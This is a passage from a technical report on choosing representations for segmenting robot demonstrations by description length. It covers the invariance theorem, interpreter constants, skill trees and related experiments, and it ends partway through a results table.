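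This advantage depended on training across many tasks. When Dong and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, BAAT averaged 70.9%, below OAT's 75.2%, and scored only 26.0% on the group with the longest tasks. Shared symbols presumably help most when different tasks contain similar movements, just as a stored phrase saves bits only if it recurs.

Li, Blank and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and success. As they enlarged their library, reconstruction kept improving after the robot's success had levelled off. Using a library from one set of tasks on another also led to a loss of 4 to 8 points that did not show up in the reconstruction error.

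*Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 22 learned quantisers with the same type of policy. Most experiments encoded every eight steps as eight symbols from an alphabet of 128, or 56 bits. Quantisers with large reconstruction errors always led to poor policies, but small errors did not guarantee good ones. Among quantisers that encode a movement in successive rounds of correction, larger errors tended to accompany higher success, with rank correlations of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.50 on three tasks.

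Part of the explanation is that a policy has to predict the symbols. The policy's training loss is a code length, the number of bits needed to encode the symbols for a receiver who already has the camera images. Chen and colleagues changed the training of their quantisers to make the symbols easier to predict. The loss fell by 10 to 12%, while the reconstruction error rose by about 7%. A full description length includes both the symbols and the error, so it could fall after such a change, even though the change looks worse by reconstruction error alone.

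Their other change was to replace some symbols with similar ones during training and require the quantiser to recover the original movement anyway. A policy that later chooses a slightly wrong symbol is then less likely to make a wildly wrong movement. The two changes together raised average success in simulation by 10 to 11 points. On a real arm that had to stack blocks, one quantiser's successes rose from 1 to 19 in 30 attempts.

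The description length of a demonstration doesn't reflect this second benefit because it counts the bits for the symbols the demonstrator's movements produced, which never include the wrong symbols a robot might choose later.

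## Why invariance up to a constant gives little protection

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can change the length of a description, but with a handful of demonstrations that limit is far larger than the differences between competing segmentations. Writing every description as a computer program therefore may not spare an engineer the effects of choosing an alphabet or a piece class, even though a general-purpose language can express straight lines in joint angles, straight lines in hand positions, and anything else a computer can calculate.

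### The theorem and its proof

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced the idea independently in the 1960s. It depends on the machine U that runs the programs:

$$C_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where |p| is the length of program p. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits.

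The theorem concerns a suitably built universal machine U, one that can imitate every other machine. For any other machine V, there is a constant b such that C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + b for every string x. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a short proof:

1. Let q be the shortest program that outputs x on V.
2. Number all possible machines, and let i be V's number, written in binary.
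3. Give U a program that consists of |i| ones, a zero, then i, then q. The ones and the zero tell U where i ends.
4. U reads i, imitates V, runs q and outputs x. The program has |q| + 2|i| + 1 bits.

The extra 2|i| + 1 bits are the same for every x. They work as an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run programs written for another. If V's number, i, is 100 bits long, the interpreter takes 201 bits.

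If V can imitate U in the same way, the two complexities of any string differ by at most c bits, where c is the length of the longer interpreter. Bédard applies this to LISP and Python, and says that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

### How large a gap has to be

To apply the theorem to segmentation, let a hypothesis H be a skill dictionary together with a rule that assigns a probability to every possible demonstration. The total description length is the length of the shortest program for H plus −log₂ P(demonstrations | H). Switching programming languages changes the first term by at most c and doesn't affect the second.

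Suppose hypothesis A is shorter than hypothesis B by g bits in language 1. In language 2, A could be up to c bits longer and B up to c bits shorter, so

$$L_2(B) - L_2(A) \;\ge\; (L_1(B) - c) - (L_1(A) + c) \;=\; g - 2c.$$

The two languages are certain to agree only if the gap g exceeds 2c. (More exactly, g has to exceed the combined length of the two interpreters.)

In the example of eight deliveries, storing GRRD and cutting before the grasp took 56.4 bits, while the intended dictionary took 76.1. If those were the totals in one universal language, a second language with c = 10 could give 66.4 and 66.1. A constant of ten bits is therefore enough to reverse a gap of 19.7 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 850,000 to 1 when code lengths are read as probabilities.

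Soklakov (2001), in *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings*, points out that MDL depends on where the minimum lies, not on its exact value, and that a small error in the values can move the minimum a long way. In his example from astronomy, Kepler's ellipses seem obviously simpler than the Copernican system of circles upon circles, but the standard theory can't establish this because the Copernican system is simpler relative to some computers.

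### How many bits an interpreter takes

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose the reference language in a non-arbitrary way, but he expected complexity estimates from reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). An estimate of the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be accurate enough with a difference of that size.

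Leonid Levin thought that some uses required a constant of no more than tens of bits, because complexity often appears as an exponent, where ten extra bits multiply the result by about a thousand. He proposed a language that he believed might achieve this, though Bauwens and colleagues know of nobody who has used it since. Their own rough estimate of the constant is 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on interpreters for languages like Pascal, which once fitted into several kilobytes.

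The exact lengths of some interpreters are known. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) encodes two minimal languages in bits and gives very compact interpreters for them. One of these languages, binary lambda calculus, builds every program by applying functions to other functions. Tromp's later web page, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives a universal machine for it that is 232 bits long. A version that reads bytes can run Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, through an interpreter of 829 bits. Tromp leaves writing a binary lambda calculus interpreter in Brainfuck as an exercise, so even for this pair of tiny languages, only one of the two lengths is known.

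The deliveries example shows how much data it would take to outweigh a given constant. The intended dictionary takes 10 more bits to store than GRRD, and it uses 7.02 bits per demonstration instead of 5.80. After n demonstrations in the same proportions, its total description is therefore about 10 + 1.21n bits longer.

| Constant c (bits) | Basis | Gap needed (bits) | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
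| 50 | Levin's hope | 100 | 75 |
| 200 | Kolmogorov's expectation | 400 | 320 |
| 829 | Brainfuck interpreter, if the reverse one is no longer | 1,658 | 1,360 |
| 10,000 | Bauwens and colleagues, low end | 20,000 | 16,500 |
| 100,000 | Bauwens and colleagues, high end | 200,000 | 165,000 |

These figures compare two fixed dictionaries. With hundreds of demonstrations, both ways of cutting would gain from storing more phrases. The gap between the best dictionary of each kind would then grow by only 0.73 bits per demonstration, and a constant of 200 would require about 530 demonstrations.

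### Codes that can't imitate each other

The codes people use for segmentation aren't universal languages. Soklakov describes the usual practice in MDL as replacing Kolmogorov complexity, just before inference, with a computable measure chosen to suit the application. The proof above then fails at its fourth step, because a code that only lists straight pieces can't run an interpreter.

Without an interpreter, the difference between two codes can grow without limit. In the two-link arm, the straight stroke took one piece in hand coordinates and two in joint angles, at 24 bits per piece. A hundred different strokes of that kind would take 2,400 bits in one code and 4,800 in the other, and each additional stroke would add 24 bits to the difference. A universal language could include the formula that converts hand positions into joint angles. If the formula took 500 bits, it would save more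 bits than it used after 21 strokes, and the difference would stop growing.

Even some universal machines have no such constant. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a machine that runs a program only if it is written twice in a row. The machine can compute any computable function, but it doubles the complexity of every string. Doubling every total would not change the rankings, but other machines of this sort could. The theorem therefore requires machines that can simulate one another by adding a fixed length to each program.

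### Recordings that leave something out

The theorem also assumes that both languages describe the same string. Two recordings of one task are usually different strings, so comparing them requires a program that converts one into the other. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller considers different ways of encoding a physical state, such as listing positions before velocities or the reverse. If every encoding is one-to-one and computable, a fixed program can translate between any two of them, and the length of that program limits the difference in complexity.

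No program can recover information that a recording omits. In the cup task, each additional second would add about 1,400 bits to the joint-angle recording and far fewer to the predicate log, so no constant bounds the difference in their lengths.

Nobody can calculate the motor strings for the deliveries from the predicate strings, or the reverse, because each alphabet omits something the other records. The invariance theorem therefore does not apply to the difference between them over the grasp, however many deliveries there are.

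### Shortest programs can't be computed

The theorem applies to two universal languages and a single recording, but there is no general way to check whether the gap exceeds 2c. Checking would require the lengths of the shortest programs, and Vitányi reproduces a proof that no program can compute them.

Suppose some program could calculate the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits, and print it. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program took 1,000 bits, a program of 1,020 bits would print a string whose shortest program has at least a million bits, which is a contradiction.

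Running all short programs for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest one that has printed the string so far, gives an upper bound on the string's complexity. The bound eventually reaches the true value, but no test can show in general that it has. For two hypotheses, this procedure gives two upper bounds, and their difference doesn't bound the true gap in either direction.

The same problem occurs on a small scale with computable codes. Merging pairs of symbols did not find the shortest description of the deliveries, and the 18-bit error was nearly as large as the gap between the two decompositions.

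Vitányi accepts two kinds of workaround. One is to assume that natural data contain only regularities that a good compressor can find, and the other is to restrict the source of the data to a class of models. Both make the calculation feasible, but the engineer again has to choose a compressor or a model class.

### Decompositions that predict the same behaviour

More data can't separate two hypotheses that give every possible demonstration the same probability. The term −log₂ P(demonstrations | H) is equal for both, so the gap between their total description lengths is always the difference between the lengths of the hypotheses themselves.

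A small change to the code puts the deliveries in this position. Suppose the sender and receiver agree that every demonstration has one of four equally likely openings, followed by a fixed ending.

| Where the cut falls | Openings | Ending | Storage beyond single symbols | Bits per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grasp | L, R, LL, RR | GRRD | 22 | 2 |
| After the grasp | LG, RG, LLG, RRG | RRD | 36 | 2 |

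Both dictionaries produce the same four strings with the same probabilities. Cutting before the grasp saves 14 bits in total, whether there are eight demonstrations or eight million. Two universal languages with an invariance constant of more than 7 bits could therefore disagree about the boundary no matter how many demonstrations are added. The 1.21 bits per demonstration in the earlier calculation came from the way Xu and colleagues' code assigns names, which also reserves bits for sequences that never occur.

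Many questions about subtasks are of this kind. For example, whether the grasp counts as the end of fetching or the start of delivering doesn't affect how the robot moves.

The problem becomes more general if a universal language may encode the demonstrations in any way. A program could compress the recording as well as possible without using subtasks, then add a rule for placing the boundaries. The rules "cut before every grasp" and "cut after every grasp" are about equally short. Bédard states a chain rule for programs that mark their own end: up to a constant, the complexity of a pair is the complexity of the first string plus that of the second given the shortest program for the first. On Tromp's machine, adding the second string requires at most 657 bits beyond its own description. Any two segmentations with short rules therefore give similar total description lengths, however long the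 recording is. The difference can grow with the recording only if the code requires the sender to encode the demonstrations using the segments.

### How far a hostile language can go

Müller shows how extreme a universal language can be. Given an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million random bits, we can define a second machine that prints this string when the program is a single 0. If the program starts with 1, the second machine runs the remaining bits on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, and no string's shortest program is more than one bit longer on it than on the ordinary machine, but the random string now has a complexity of one bit.

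An engineer could build a recording into the description language with any chosen boundaries, and that segmentation would then have the shortest description. Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" similarly makes an odd prediction easy to state. The invariance theorem still holds because an interpreter for this language, written in the original one, has to contain the recording's million bits.

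More data would eventually reveal a language's bias towards false predictions, but not its bias towards one of several hypotheses that make the same predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) show how long such a bias can last in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

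A universal language can put nearly all the weight on one environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. The agent therefore keeps to the policy unless its expected reward falls below a threshold ε, and while it does so, it never sees evidence that deviating is safe. With ε = 0.001, this environment starts with 99.9% of the weight and keeps it. Running ordinary programs in this language takes only 10 extra bits.

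Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no invariance theorem. The language influences which actions the agent tries, and so which evidence it gets, whereas a segmenter only reads a finished recording. But the unchanging weight and the 14 bits in the deliveries have the same cause, which is that the evidence is equally probable under the rival hypotheses.

One possible safeguard is to accept only languages with short interpreters to and from a reference machine. This would exclude Müller's machine, but it might not exclude one that enforces a policy as simple as "do nothing", because a policy that takes few bits to describe adds little to the interpreter's length. Leike and Hutter also object that the rule only replaces the choice of language with the choice of reference machine.

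### Using a very small machine

Requiring a tiny reference machine leaves less room for hidden biases. It rules out the crudest tricks, such as building in a million-bit recording, which would not fit in Tromp's 232 bits.

It doesn't identify a single machine, however. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several tiny universal machines, and measuring which is smallest requires a language to describe them in. Müller tried to avoid this by having universal computers emulate one another at random. Computers that are hard to emulate, such as the one with the stored string, should then come up rarely, and the long-run frequencies would provide a natural weighting. But he proved that no stable frequencies exist for the set of all universal computers.

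For a few short demonstrations, the fixed parts of each program also take more bits than the regularities save. On Tromp's machine, a program that copies its input takes 4 bits plus the input, and one that writes its input twice takes 66 bits plus the input. The eight deliveries consist of four strings that occur twice each. Copying all eight takes 92 bits, while supplying four and doubling them takes 110, so the doubling program gives a longer description even though every string has an exact duplicate.

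Using a small machine doesn't remove the effect of the choice of recording, either. If the engineer records joint angles, a program for a straight hand movement has to contain the conversion formula, but a program for a straight joint movement doesn't. If the engineer records hand positions, the reverse is true. Movements that are straight in the recorded variables therefore get programs that are shorter by roughly the formula's length. Müller calls a change of encoding "renaming" and argues that no definition of complexity can avoid the ambiguity it creates, so every attempt to remove the constant must fail.

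Soklakov suggests considering only reference computers that could realistically exist. He compares human brains to reference computers that differ from one another but are similar enough for people to agree on fine distinctions of simplicity. This comparison might justify a particular language for describing human demonstrations, but only with evidence about how people represent what they do.

### Rankings from small Turing machines

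Another approach is to measure many small machines and see whether they agree. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) did this in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* with Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They considered all machines with two symbols and up to five internal states. About 26.6 trillion of these have five states, but they used symmetries to skip many of the machines.

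Soler-Toscano and colleagues counted how often each string appeared as the output of a machine that stopped. Levin's coding theorem states that the complexity of a string equals −log₂ of the probability that a random program prints it, up to a constant. A string printed by one in 1,024 of the machines that stop would therefore get an estimated complexity of about 10 bits. These estimates agreed with a second measure, the number of instructions used by the smallest machine that printed the string. The researchers call the estimates stable and meaningful even for short strings.

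Vitányi objects that the method leaves out the constant in the coding theorem. He puts this constant at well over 100 bits because the theorem's proof uses a complicated decoding machine, while the estimated complexities are below about 20 bits. He calls the method suggestive but says nobody can prove it correct in its current form.

His criticism shows that the numbers can't be treated as Kolmogorov complexities. It matters less for rankings, since two measures may agree on these in practice even if no theorem guarantees it. But both measures here came from the same family of machines, so their agreement is weak evidence about languages designed differently. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), which applies the method to short strings, acknowledges that different Turing machines can rank such strings differently. It proposes averaging over random machines, but the average depends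 on how the machines are drawn.

These results also provide little evidence about demonstrations. The eight deliveries take 88 bits written out in full, far more than the complexities in these experiments. The experiments also ranked strings, whereas a segmenter has to rank different ways of dividing the same string.

### Collecting more demonstrations

The best defence of the theorem is that a growing gap eventually exceeds any constant, and this works well for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a result about Solomonoff's method, which predicts the next symbol by weighting all programs according to their length. On any sequence that a deterministic program can generate, the complexity of the sequence limits the number of wrong predictions. A different universal machine changes this limit only by a constant, which hardly matters over a million predictions.

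The constant can matter a lot over a short sequence. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program has more than m bits, the result doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. With a constant of 200 bits, the result may therefore guarantee nothing about the 44 motor symbols in the eight deliveries.

Robotics datasets vary widely in size. Niekum and colleagues used seven demonstrations of the whiteboard task, and seven deliveries would give a gap of 18.5 bits, enough only for constants up to 9. If the gap grew at the same rate, the 1,693 demonstrations in *CoBoVLA* would be enough for constants up to about 1,000. However, only the demonstrations for which the competing decompositions make different predictions would add to the gap.

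Finely measured movements can produce a large gap much sooner. When the hand hovered and then moved sideways, twenty readings were enough to give the cut an advantage of 240 bits. But that advantage exists only if each piece must be a straight line. In a universal language, one short formula can describe a path that stays still for ten steps and then moves at constant speed, so the whole path can count as a single piece.

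Müller's later work instead relies only on predictions that stay the same, or nearly the same, across universal languages, according to *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024). The equivalent rule for segmentation would keep only the boundaries that appear in every language on a list. For the two-link arm, at a tolerance of 0.15, this rule would keep only the boundary at or near the turn and so recover the demonstrator's two movements. For the distances and their logarithms, it would keep no boundaries. Adding a language to the list can only remove boundaries, and if the list contained every universal language, none would remain.

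## Letting description length choose the representation

An engineer who can't decide between joint angles and hand poses can list both, find the shortest description in each, and keep the shorter one. Identifying the chosen representation takes only a few bits, so the total is at most a few bits longer than the shortest description in any listed representation. This bound is far tighter than the invariance theorem's, but it only guarantees a short description. The method also can't find a segmentation unless it gives the shortest description in one of the listed representations.

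### What a list costs

Suppose the sender and receiver agree beforehand on m languages, and L_j(x) is the length of the shortest description of recording x in language j. The sender works out all m descriptions, sends the number of the best language, and then sends the description itself. The number takes log₂ m bits if all languages have equally long names, so the total is

$$L(x) = \log_2 m + \min_j L_j(x).$$

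With m languages on the list, the total length is never more than log₂ m bits above that of the best language, whatever the recording. That is one bit for two languages and three bits for eight. Grünwald gives the same proof for any finite set of codes. The sender has to include the language's number because the receiver needs it to read the bits that follow.

Comparing bit totals requires every description to reproduce the same recording to the same precision. Otherwise, the cup task's short predicate log would have a lower total than the joint angles, however badly it divided the task.

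Even a fair comparison can fail to favor one representation. In the two-link arm example, at a tolerance of 0.15, the stroke and the arc take 72 bits in either language, so description length gives no reason to prefer one. The decomposition in each language also includes a cut that the demonstrator didn't intend.

A mixture code avoids the choice by averaging the probabilities that the languages give to the recording:

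$$L_{\text{mix}}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_j \frac{1}{m}\, 2^{-L_j(x)}.$$

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so this code is never longer than the one that names a language. When the descriptions tie at 72 bits, it takes 72 bits instead of 73. It doesn't select a segmentation, but each language's share of the sum can serve as a weight for its boundaries. In the tie, the boundary at the turn gets the full weight, and the two unintended cuts get half each. At a tolerance of 0.10, the hand description is 24 bits shorter, so its weight is about 17 million times as large. The unintended cut at the top of the arc then gets almost the full weight too.

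### Naming a language for each piece

The language can also change within a recording. Suppose each piece of the arm's motion begins with one bit indicating whether it is straight in hand space or in joint space, so that a piece takes 25 bits instead of 24. The stroke is one piece in hand space and the arc is one piece in joint space, so the total is 50 bits, compared with 72 in either language alone. No other pair of pieces fits the recording, so the shortest description has a single boundary, at or very near the turn, and recovers the demonstrator's two movements.

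Both pieces fit exactly, so a tighter tolerance doesn't lengthen the mixed description. At a tolerance of 0.05, it still takes 50 bits, while the better single language takes 96. But to convert between the two kinds of piece, the receiver needs to know the link lengths and which way the elbow bends.

This worked because both shapes the demonstrator used were on the list. If the hand had circled a cup, neither kind of piece would have fitted, and the description would have split the circle into several parts. Adding shapes can also remove a boundary that should be there. Suppose a third kind of piece goes out along a straight line and returns along an arc. Naming one of three kinds takes 1.6 bits, and the other 24 bits can give the turning point and the duration. A single 25.6-bit piece describes the whole recording, with no boundary at the turn.

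Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, work out what it costs to switch between K models along a sequence of N steps. With s switches, their code takes at most about

$$(s+1)\log_2 K + s \log_2 (N/s)$$

bits to specify which model applies when. For two languages, 400 readings and one switch, that is 2 bits to name the languages and 8.6 bits to locate the switch. A segmentation already includes the location, as the duration of a piece, so only the names are extra. In their experiments on image datasets, codes that could switch did significantly better than a mixture that assumed one model throughout, because the best model changed as the data accumulated.

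### Skill trees

Robotics researchers have chosen a representation separately for each piece since at least 2010. They choose from a list of "abstractions", each a small set of variables and a set of commands. Konidaris and Barto, in *Efficient Skill Learning Using Abstraction Selection*, showed how to choose an abstraction for a single skill. Konidaris, Kuindersma and colleagues (2010), in *Constructing Skill Trees for Reinforcement Learning Agents from Demonstration Trajectories*, combined that choice with segmentation, and they describe the method in full in *Robot Learning from Demonstration by Constructing Skill Trees*. This method produced four pieces from Zeng and Kuipers's block-stacking recording.

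The method looks for the most probable sequence of pieces and abstractions. Converted into bits, a piece of n readings with abstraction q takes

$$-\log_2 p(q) - \log_2 g(n) - \log_2 P(R_1,\dots,R_n \mid q).$$

Here p(q) is the prior probability of the abstraction, and g(n) is the probability that a piece lasts n readings. R is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the task. To calculate the last term, the method predicts the returns from the abstraction's variables by linear regression and averages over all possible coefficients and noise levels, which automatically penalises abstractions with more coefficients.

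Konidaris and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot with arms. An expert steered it along a corridor, through a door and up to a panel. Coloured markers were on the door, the panel and the back wall. The library paired each of three colours with both the robot's hand and its torso, which made six abstractions. The expected length of a piece was 50 readings. If the six abstractions are equally probable, a new piece adds about 8.2 bits before any coefficients, 2.6 for the abstraction and 5.6 for the boundary.

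| Piece | Body part | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the door | Torso | Purple |
| Push the door open | Hand | Purple |
| Drive towards the wall | Torso | Orange |
| Turn towards the end wall | Torso | Yellow |
| Drive to the panel | Torso | Purple |
| Press the panel | Hand | Purple |

Noise in the robot's perception made three of twelve demonstrations unusable. The researchers judged that the method segmented the other nine sensibly, and the method merged eight of them into one chain of skills. In four recordings, the robot was slow to start moving after opening the door, and the method turned this delay into a "wait skill", which the researchers removed by hand.

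Three of the five boundaries in the table fall where the operator switched between driving and moving the hand. The researchers required a boundary at every such switch, though they report that dropping this rule seemed to move boundaries by only a few readings. The other two come entirely from a change of marker, so they are the clearest cases of a boundary that depends on choosing a language for each piece.

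All six abstractions have to predict the same returns, which makes the comparison between them fair. But the reward was −1 at every reading, so the return depended only on how much time was left. The method in effect picks the marker whose distance best predicts the remaining time, and it doesn't describe the path of the hand.

In a second experiment, the demonstrator was a program, so the intended decomposition is known. The robot had learned to use a fixed set of built-in controllers to press a button, pull a handle, go through a door and press a switch. All five recordings gave the same ten skills, but these didn't match the controllers one for one. The method usually split a run of the navigation controller into turning to line up with an object and driving towards it. It also merged pairs of arm controllers, such as extending the arm and then pushing further, into one skill. Lining up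 and driving are two phases of the navigation controller, so the method found real structure, but not at the level where the program chose its actions.

Konidaris and colleagues point out that a single demonstration may not reveal which abstraction is relevant, for example if the robot and two markers stay in line throughout. They also acknowledge that the library takes significant effort to design, though in principle only once. A later paper co-written by Konidaris and Barto, *Learning grounded finite-state representations from unstructured demonstrations* (Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, 2015), names the limited time of expert programmers as a main limit on what robots can do.

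### Constants, lines and waves

Hu, Rakthanmanon and colleagues (2014), in *Using the minimum description length to discover the intrinsic cardinality and dimensionality of time series*, use description length directly to choose among three options: constant levels, straight lines, and a sum of waves that covers the whole series (a Fourier description). They call these representations, but all three describe the same recorded numbers, so in this report's terms they are piece classes. A Fourier description has no boundaries, so if it is the shortest, there is no segmentation.

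They first round the series to at most 256 levels so that every description reproduces the same whole numbers. The score is the length of a two-part code. One part encodes the differences between the model and the data with a Huffman code, which gives common values shorter codewords.

Their worked example is a series of 24 readings on a scale of 16 levels, which rises from 1 to 12 and then falls to 7. Describing the series with a single constant takes 86 bits, 4 for the constant and 82 for the errors. Describing it with two constants takes 78 bits, 8 for the constants, 5 for the boundary between them, and 65 for the errors. The second description is shorter, so the procedure then tries three constants, then four, and then the other piece classes.

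On a standard test series of twelve flat pieces with added noise, the method chose constants over lines and waves, and found the right number of pieces and distinct levels. In muscle activity data from a professional inline skater, it found three levels, although a casual look suggests two. Physiologists had already identified the third as an extra push at the end of each stroke.

Hu and colleagues also tested what happens when the right shape isn't on the list. They added a steadily increasing slope to the test series but allowed only constant pieces. Once the slope exceeded 0.3, the method got both the number of pieces and the number of levels wrong. When they allowed all three piece classes again, it chose straight lines and got both numbers right.

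Another version chooses a constant, a line or a parabola for each piece, which take 8, 16 and 24 bits respectively. On an artificial series of eight pieces, it recovered the four constants, two lines and two parabolas used to build the series. The description length leaves out the 1.6 bits per piece needed to name the shape, but the total of 13 bits would hardly have mattered on a series of 800 readings.

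For 86 years of flow data from the Senegal River, the method chose two constant pieces, where an earlier study had chosen five. Hu and colleagues consider two pieces at least as plausible as five, but say there is no ground truth. They describe the method as essentially parameter-free, though they acknowledge that someone still has to specify which model classes to search.

### Charging for a learned encoder

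A neural network can learn a representation instead of selecting one from a list. Such a network, called an encoder, turns camera images or joint readings into new variables for the segmenter. If the encoder was trained on the demonstrations being segmented, the description has to include the bits needed to specify the encoder.

Suppose an encoder learns to output the time since the demonstration began. Every recording becomes a straight line in this variable, so the shortest segmentation has one piece. A second network can reconstruct the movement from the time, but only because its weights store the movement. If the description length doesn't count those weights, it will be shorter with this representation than with any other.

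A network with a million weights takes 16 million bits to transmit at 16 bits per weight, over a thousand times the length of the joint-angle recording of the cup task. Spread over 1,693 demonstrations, the number in *CoBoVLA*, that is still about 9,500 bits per demonstration. But the total depends on how the weights are encoded, and at 4 bits per weight it falls to 4 million bits. If the network learned from images that the receiver already has, the sender could transmit the training program instead, which might be shorter still.

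The engineer now needs a language for describing encoders. Listing such languages doesn't end the regress, because somebody has to write the list and decide how long the names on it are. Grünwald describes a code for an endless list in which naming the k-th entry takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, so the first entry takes 1 bit and the thousandth takes 20.9. Moving a language from first place to thousandth adds 19.9 bits, slightly more than the 19.7-bit difference between the two ways of cutting the eight deliveries. Grünwald says that any fixed code for hypotheses eventually leads to the right one in a wide range of cases, but that it isn't clear how to design a code that works well on small samples.

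A prequential code avoids writing down some of the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first item using the model's prediction, both train on that item, and they repeat this for each later item. A model with too many weights predicts badly at first, which lengthens the description, so nobody has to decide how many bits a weight takes. The sender and receiver still have to agree on the model's design and the training procedure.

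Li, Bornschein and Hutter use this code to compare encoders pretrained on a large collection of images. For each encoder, they train small models on its output and count the bits needed to encode the labels of 19 other image datasets. The labels are the same for every encoder, so the totals are comparable. One of the six encoders ranked third with a linear model on top, fifth with deeper models and sixth by description length, although the differences among the lower ranks were not statistically significant.

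These comparisons don't count the bits needed to describe the encoders. This is reasonable if the encoders were fixed before the new data was seen, as a standard programming language would be. The same approach could compare encoders for demonstrations by counting the bits needed to encode the recorded actions when the receiver already has the camera images. The comparison would not be fair if an encoder had been trained on those same demonstrations.

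Another way to avoid counting the bits needed to describe a model is to score it on demonstrations it hasn't seen. *DDCO*, a method for learning skills from demonstrations, chooses the number of skills by the probability they assign to held-out demonstrations. Memorising the training demonstrations doesn't improve a network's score on this test, but the held-out demonstrations can't be used for training, and demonstrations may be scarce.

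The method of counting an encoder's bits matters less when many tasks share the encoder. Kroemer and colleagues describe how a robot can reuse a learned representation of objects across related tasks, such as opening different doors. For an encoder with a million weights, using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shortens the total description by 12 million bits, which is 12 bits per task over a million tasks but 12,000 over a thousand. For a single task with a handful of demonstrations, the counting method can easily determine which encoder gives the shortest total description. As with the grasp in the deliveries example, adding tasks doesn't help choose between two encoders that predict all of them equally well.

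### Keeping the boundaries that survive

An easier check is to keep only the boundaries that appear at the same time in every language, to within a short interval. For the two-link arm, this rule left only the boundary at its turn. The rule compares times instead of bit totals, so an engineer can use it even on languages that don't reproduce the same data, such as joint angles and predicates.

The interval has to be short, or boundaries will match by chance. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, and each language places ten boundaries. If boundaries within 25 steps of each other count as a match, a boundary in one language has about a 41% chance of matching at least one of ten placed at random. With a third language, the chance of matching a boundary in both of the others falls to 17%. A wide interval can also hide a real disagreement. In the deliveries, the motor alphabet places a boundary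 just before the grasp and the predicate alphabet places one just after it, so an interval longer than the grasp would count them as the same boundary.

Hu and colleagues ran a limited version of this check by varying the number of levels in their test series. The method found twelve pieces at every setting from 512 levels down to 4, and the number changed only at three or two levels. This shows that the count doesn't depend much on precision, but they did not try other variables or piece classes.

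Agreement means little if the languages are nearly the same. For example, correctly converting a measurement between centimetres, inches and metres adds no evidence beyond the original measurement.

Languages that look different can also share a bias. Suppose the demonstrator hesitates for a second halfway through the straight stroke, so that the hand and the joints both stop. Both languages require each piece to change at a constant rate, so at a tolerance of 0.15 both place one boundary near the start of the pause and another near its end. The check now keeps three boundaries, two of which come from the hesitation. If three languages each had a 20% chance of placing a false boundary at a given moment, all three would do so only 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but could do so 20% of the time if the same pause triggered all three errors.

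Shared biases can also hide a boundary, because every language that looks for abrupt changes may miss a smooth transition between two subtasks.

The engineer can make the check stricter by adding a language without the suspected bias. A language that records the hand's path but not its timing would omit the hesitation, so the two false boundaries would disappear. But if the demonstrator had stopped on purpose, to let a cup finish filling, the same language would remove the boundaries of a real subtask.

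## Whether the representation already contains the intended structure

Adding a language to remove boundaries at a hesitation requires some idea of where the boundaries ought to be. If engineers choose representations with that idea in mind, a segmentation that matches the intended subtasks may only be returning what they put in. The charge of circularity goes like this:

1. The designer knows the intended subtasks.
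2. The designer chooses variables in which those subtasks have short descriptions.
3. Minimising description length therefore returns those subtasks.
4. The match confirms the designer's choice of variables. It is not evidence of what the demonstrator intended.

Designers don't always know the subtasks or choose variables to suit them. Someone looking casually at the skater's muscle activity, for example, would have missed its third level, and many designers record joint angles simply because the robot outputs them. Even a well-chosen representation doesn't guarantee the intended structure. Konidaris and colleagues designed their library of abstractions themselves, but the resulting skills didn't match their robot's known controllers one to one.

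The objection that the representation already contains the intended structure is more serious when the designers know the subtasks and the variables suit those subtasks. Both were true when Jiang and colleagues tested LOVE.

### A grid world where every subtask ends in the same action

In this experiment, Jiang and colleagues recorded 2,000 demonstrations by a program that collected objects in a 10 × 10 grid with walls. Each grid contained six objects, drawn from ten types. The program had a list of three to collect in order, and it searched for the shortest route. The recorded state had one layer for each type of object, one for the agent and one for the walls. The five possible actions were a step in each of four directions and "pick up".

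The reference decomposition had one segment per object, covering the walk to the object and the pick-up. A rule that cuts after every "pick up" would reproduce it exactly, without any learning.

LOVE doesn't contain that rule. It minimises the product of the number of skills used in a demonstration and the average number of bits needed to name one, while keeping the reconstruction accurate. Jiang and colleagues also tested each factor alone. In the table, precision is the share of a method's boundaries that are in the reference, recall is the share of reference boundaries that the method finds, and F1 combines the two.

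| Training objective | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only (VTA) | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood only, skills of at least three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood and bits per name | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
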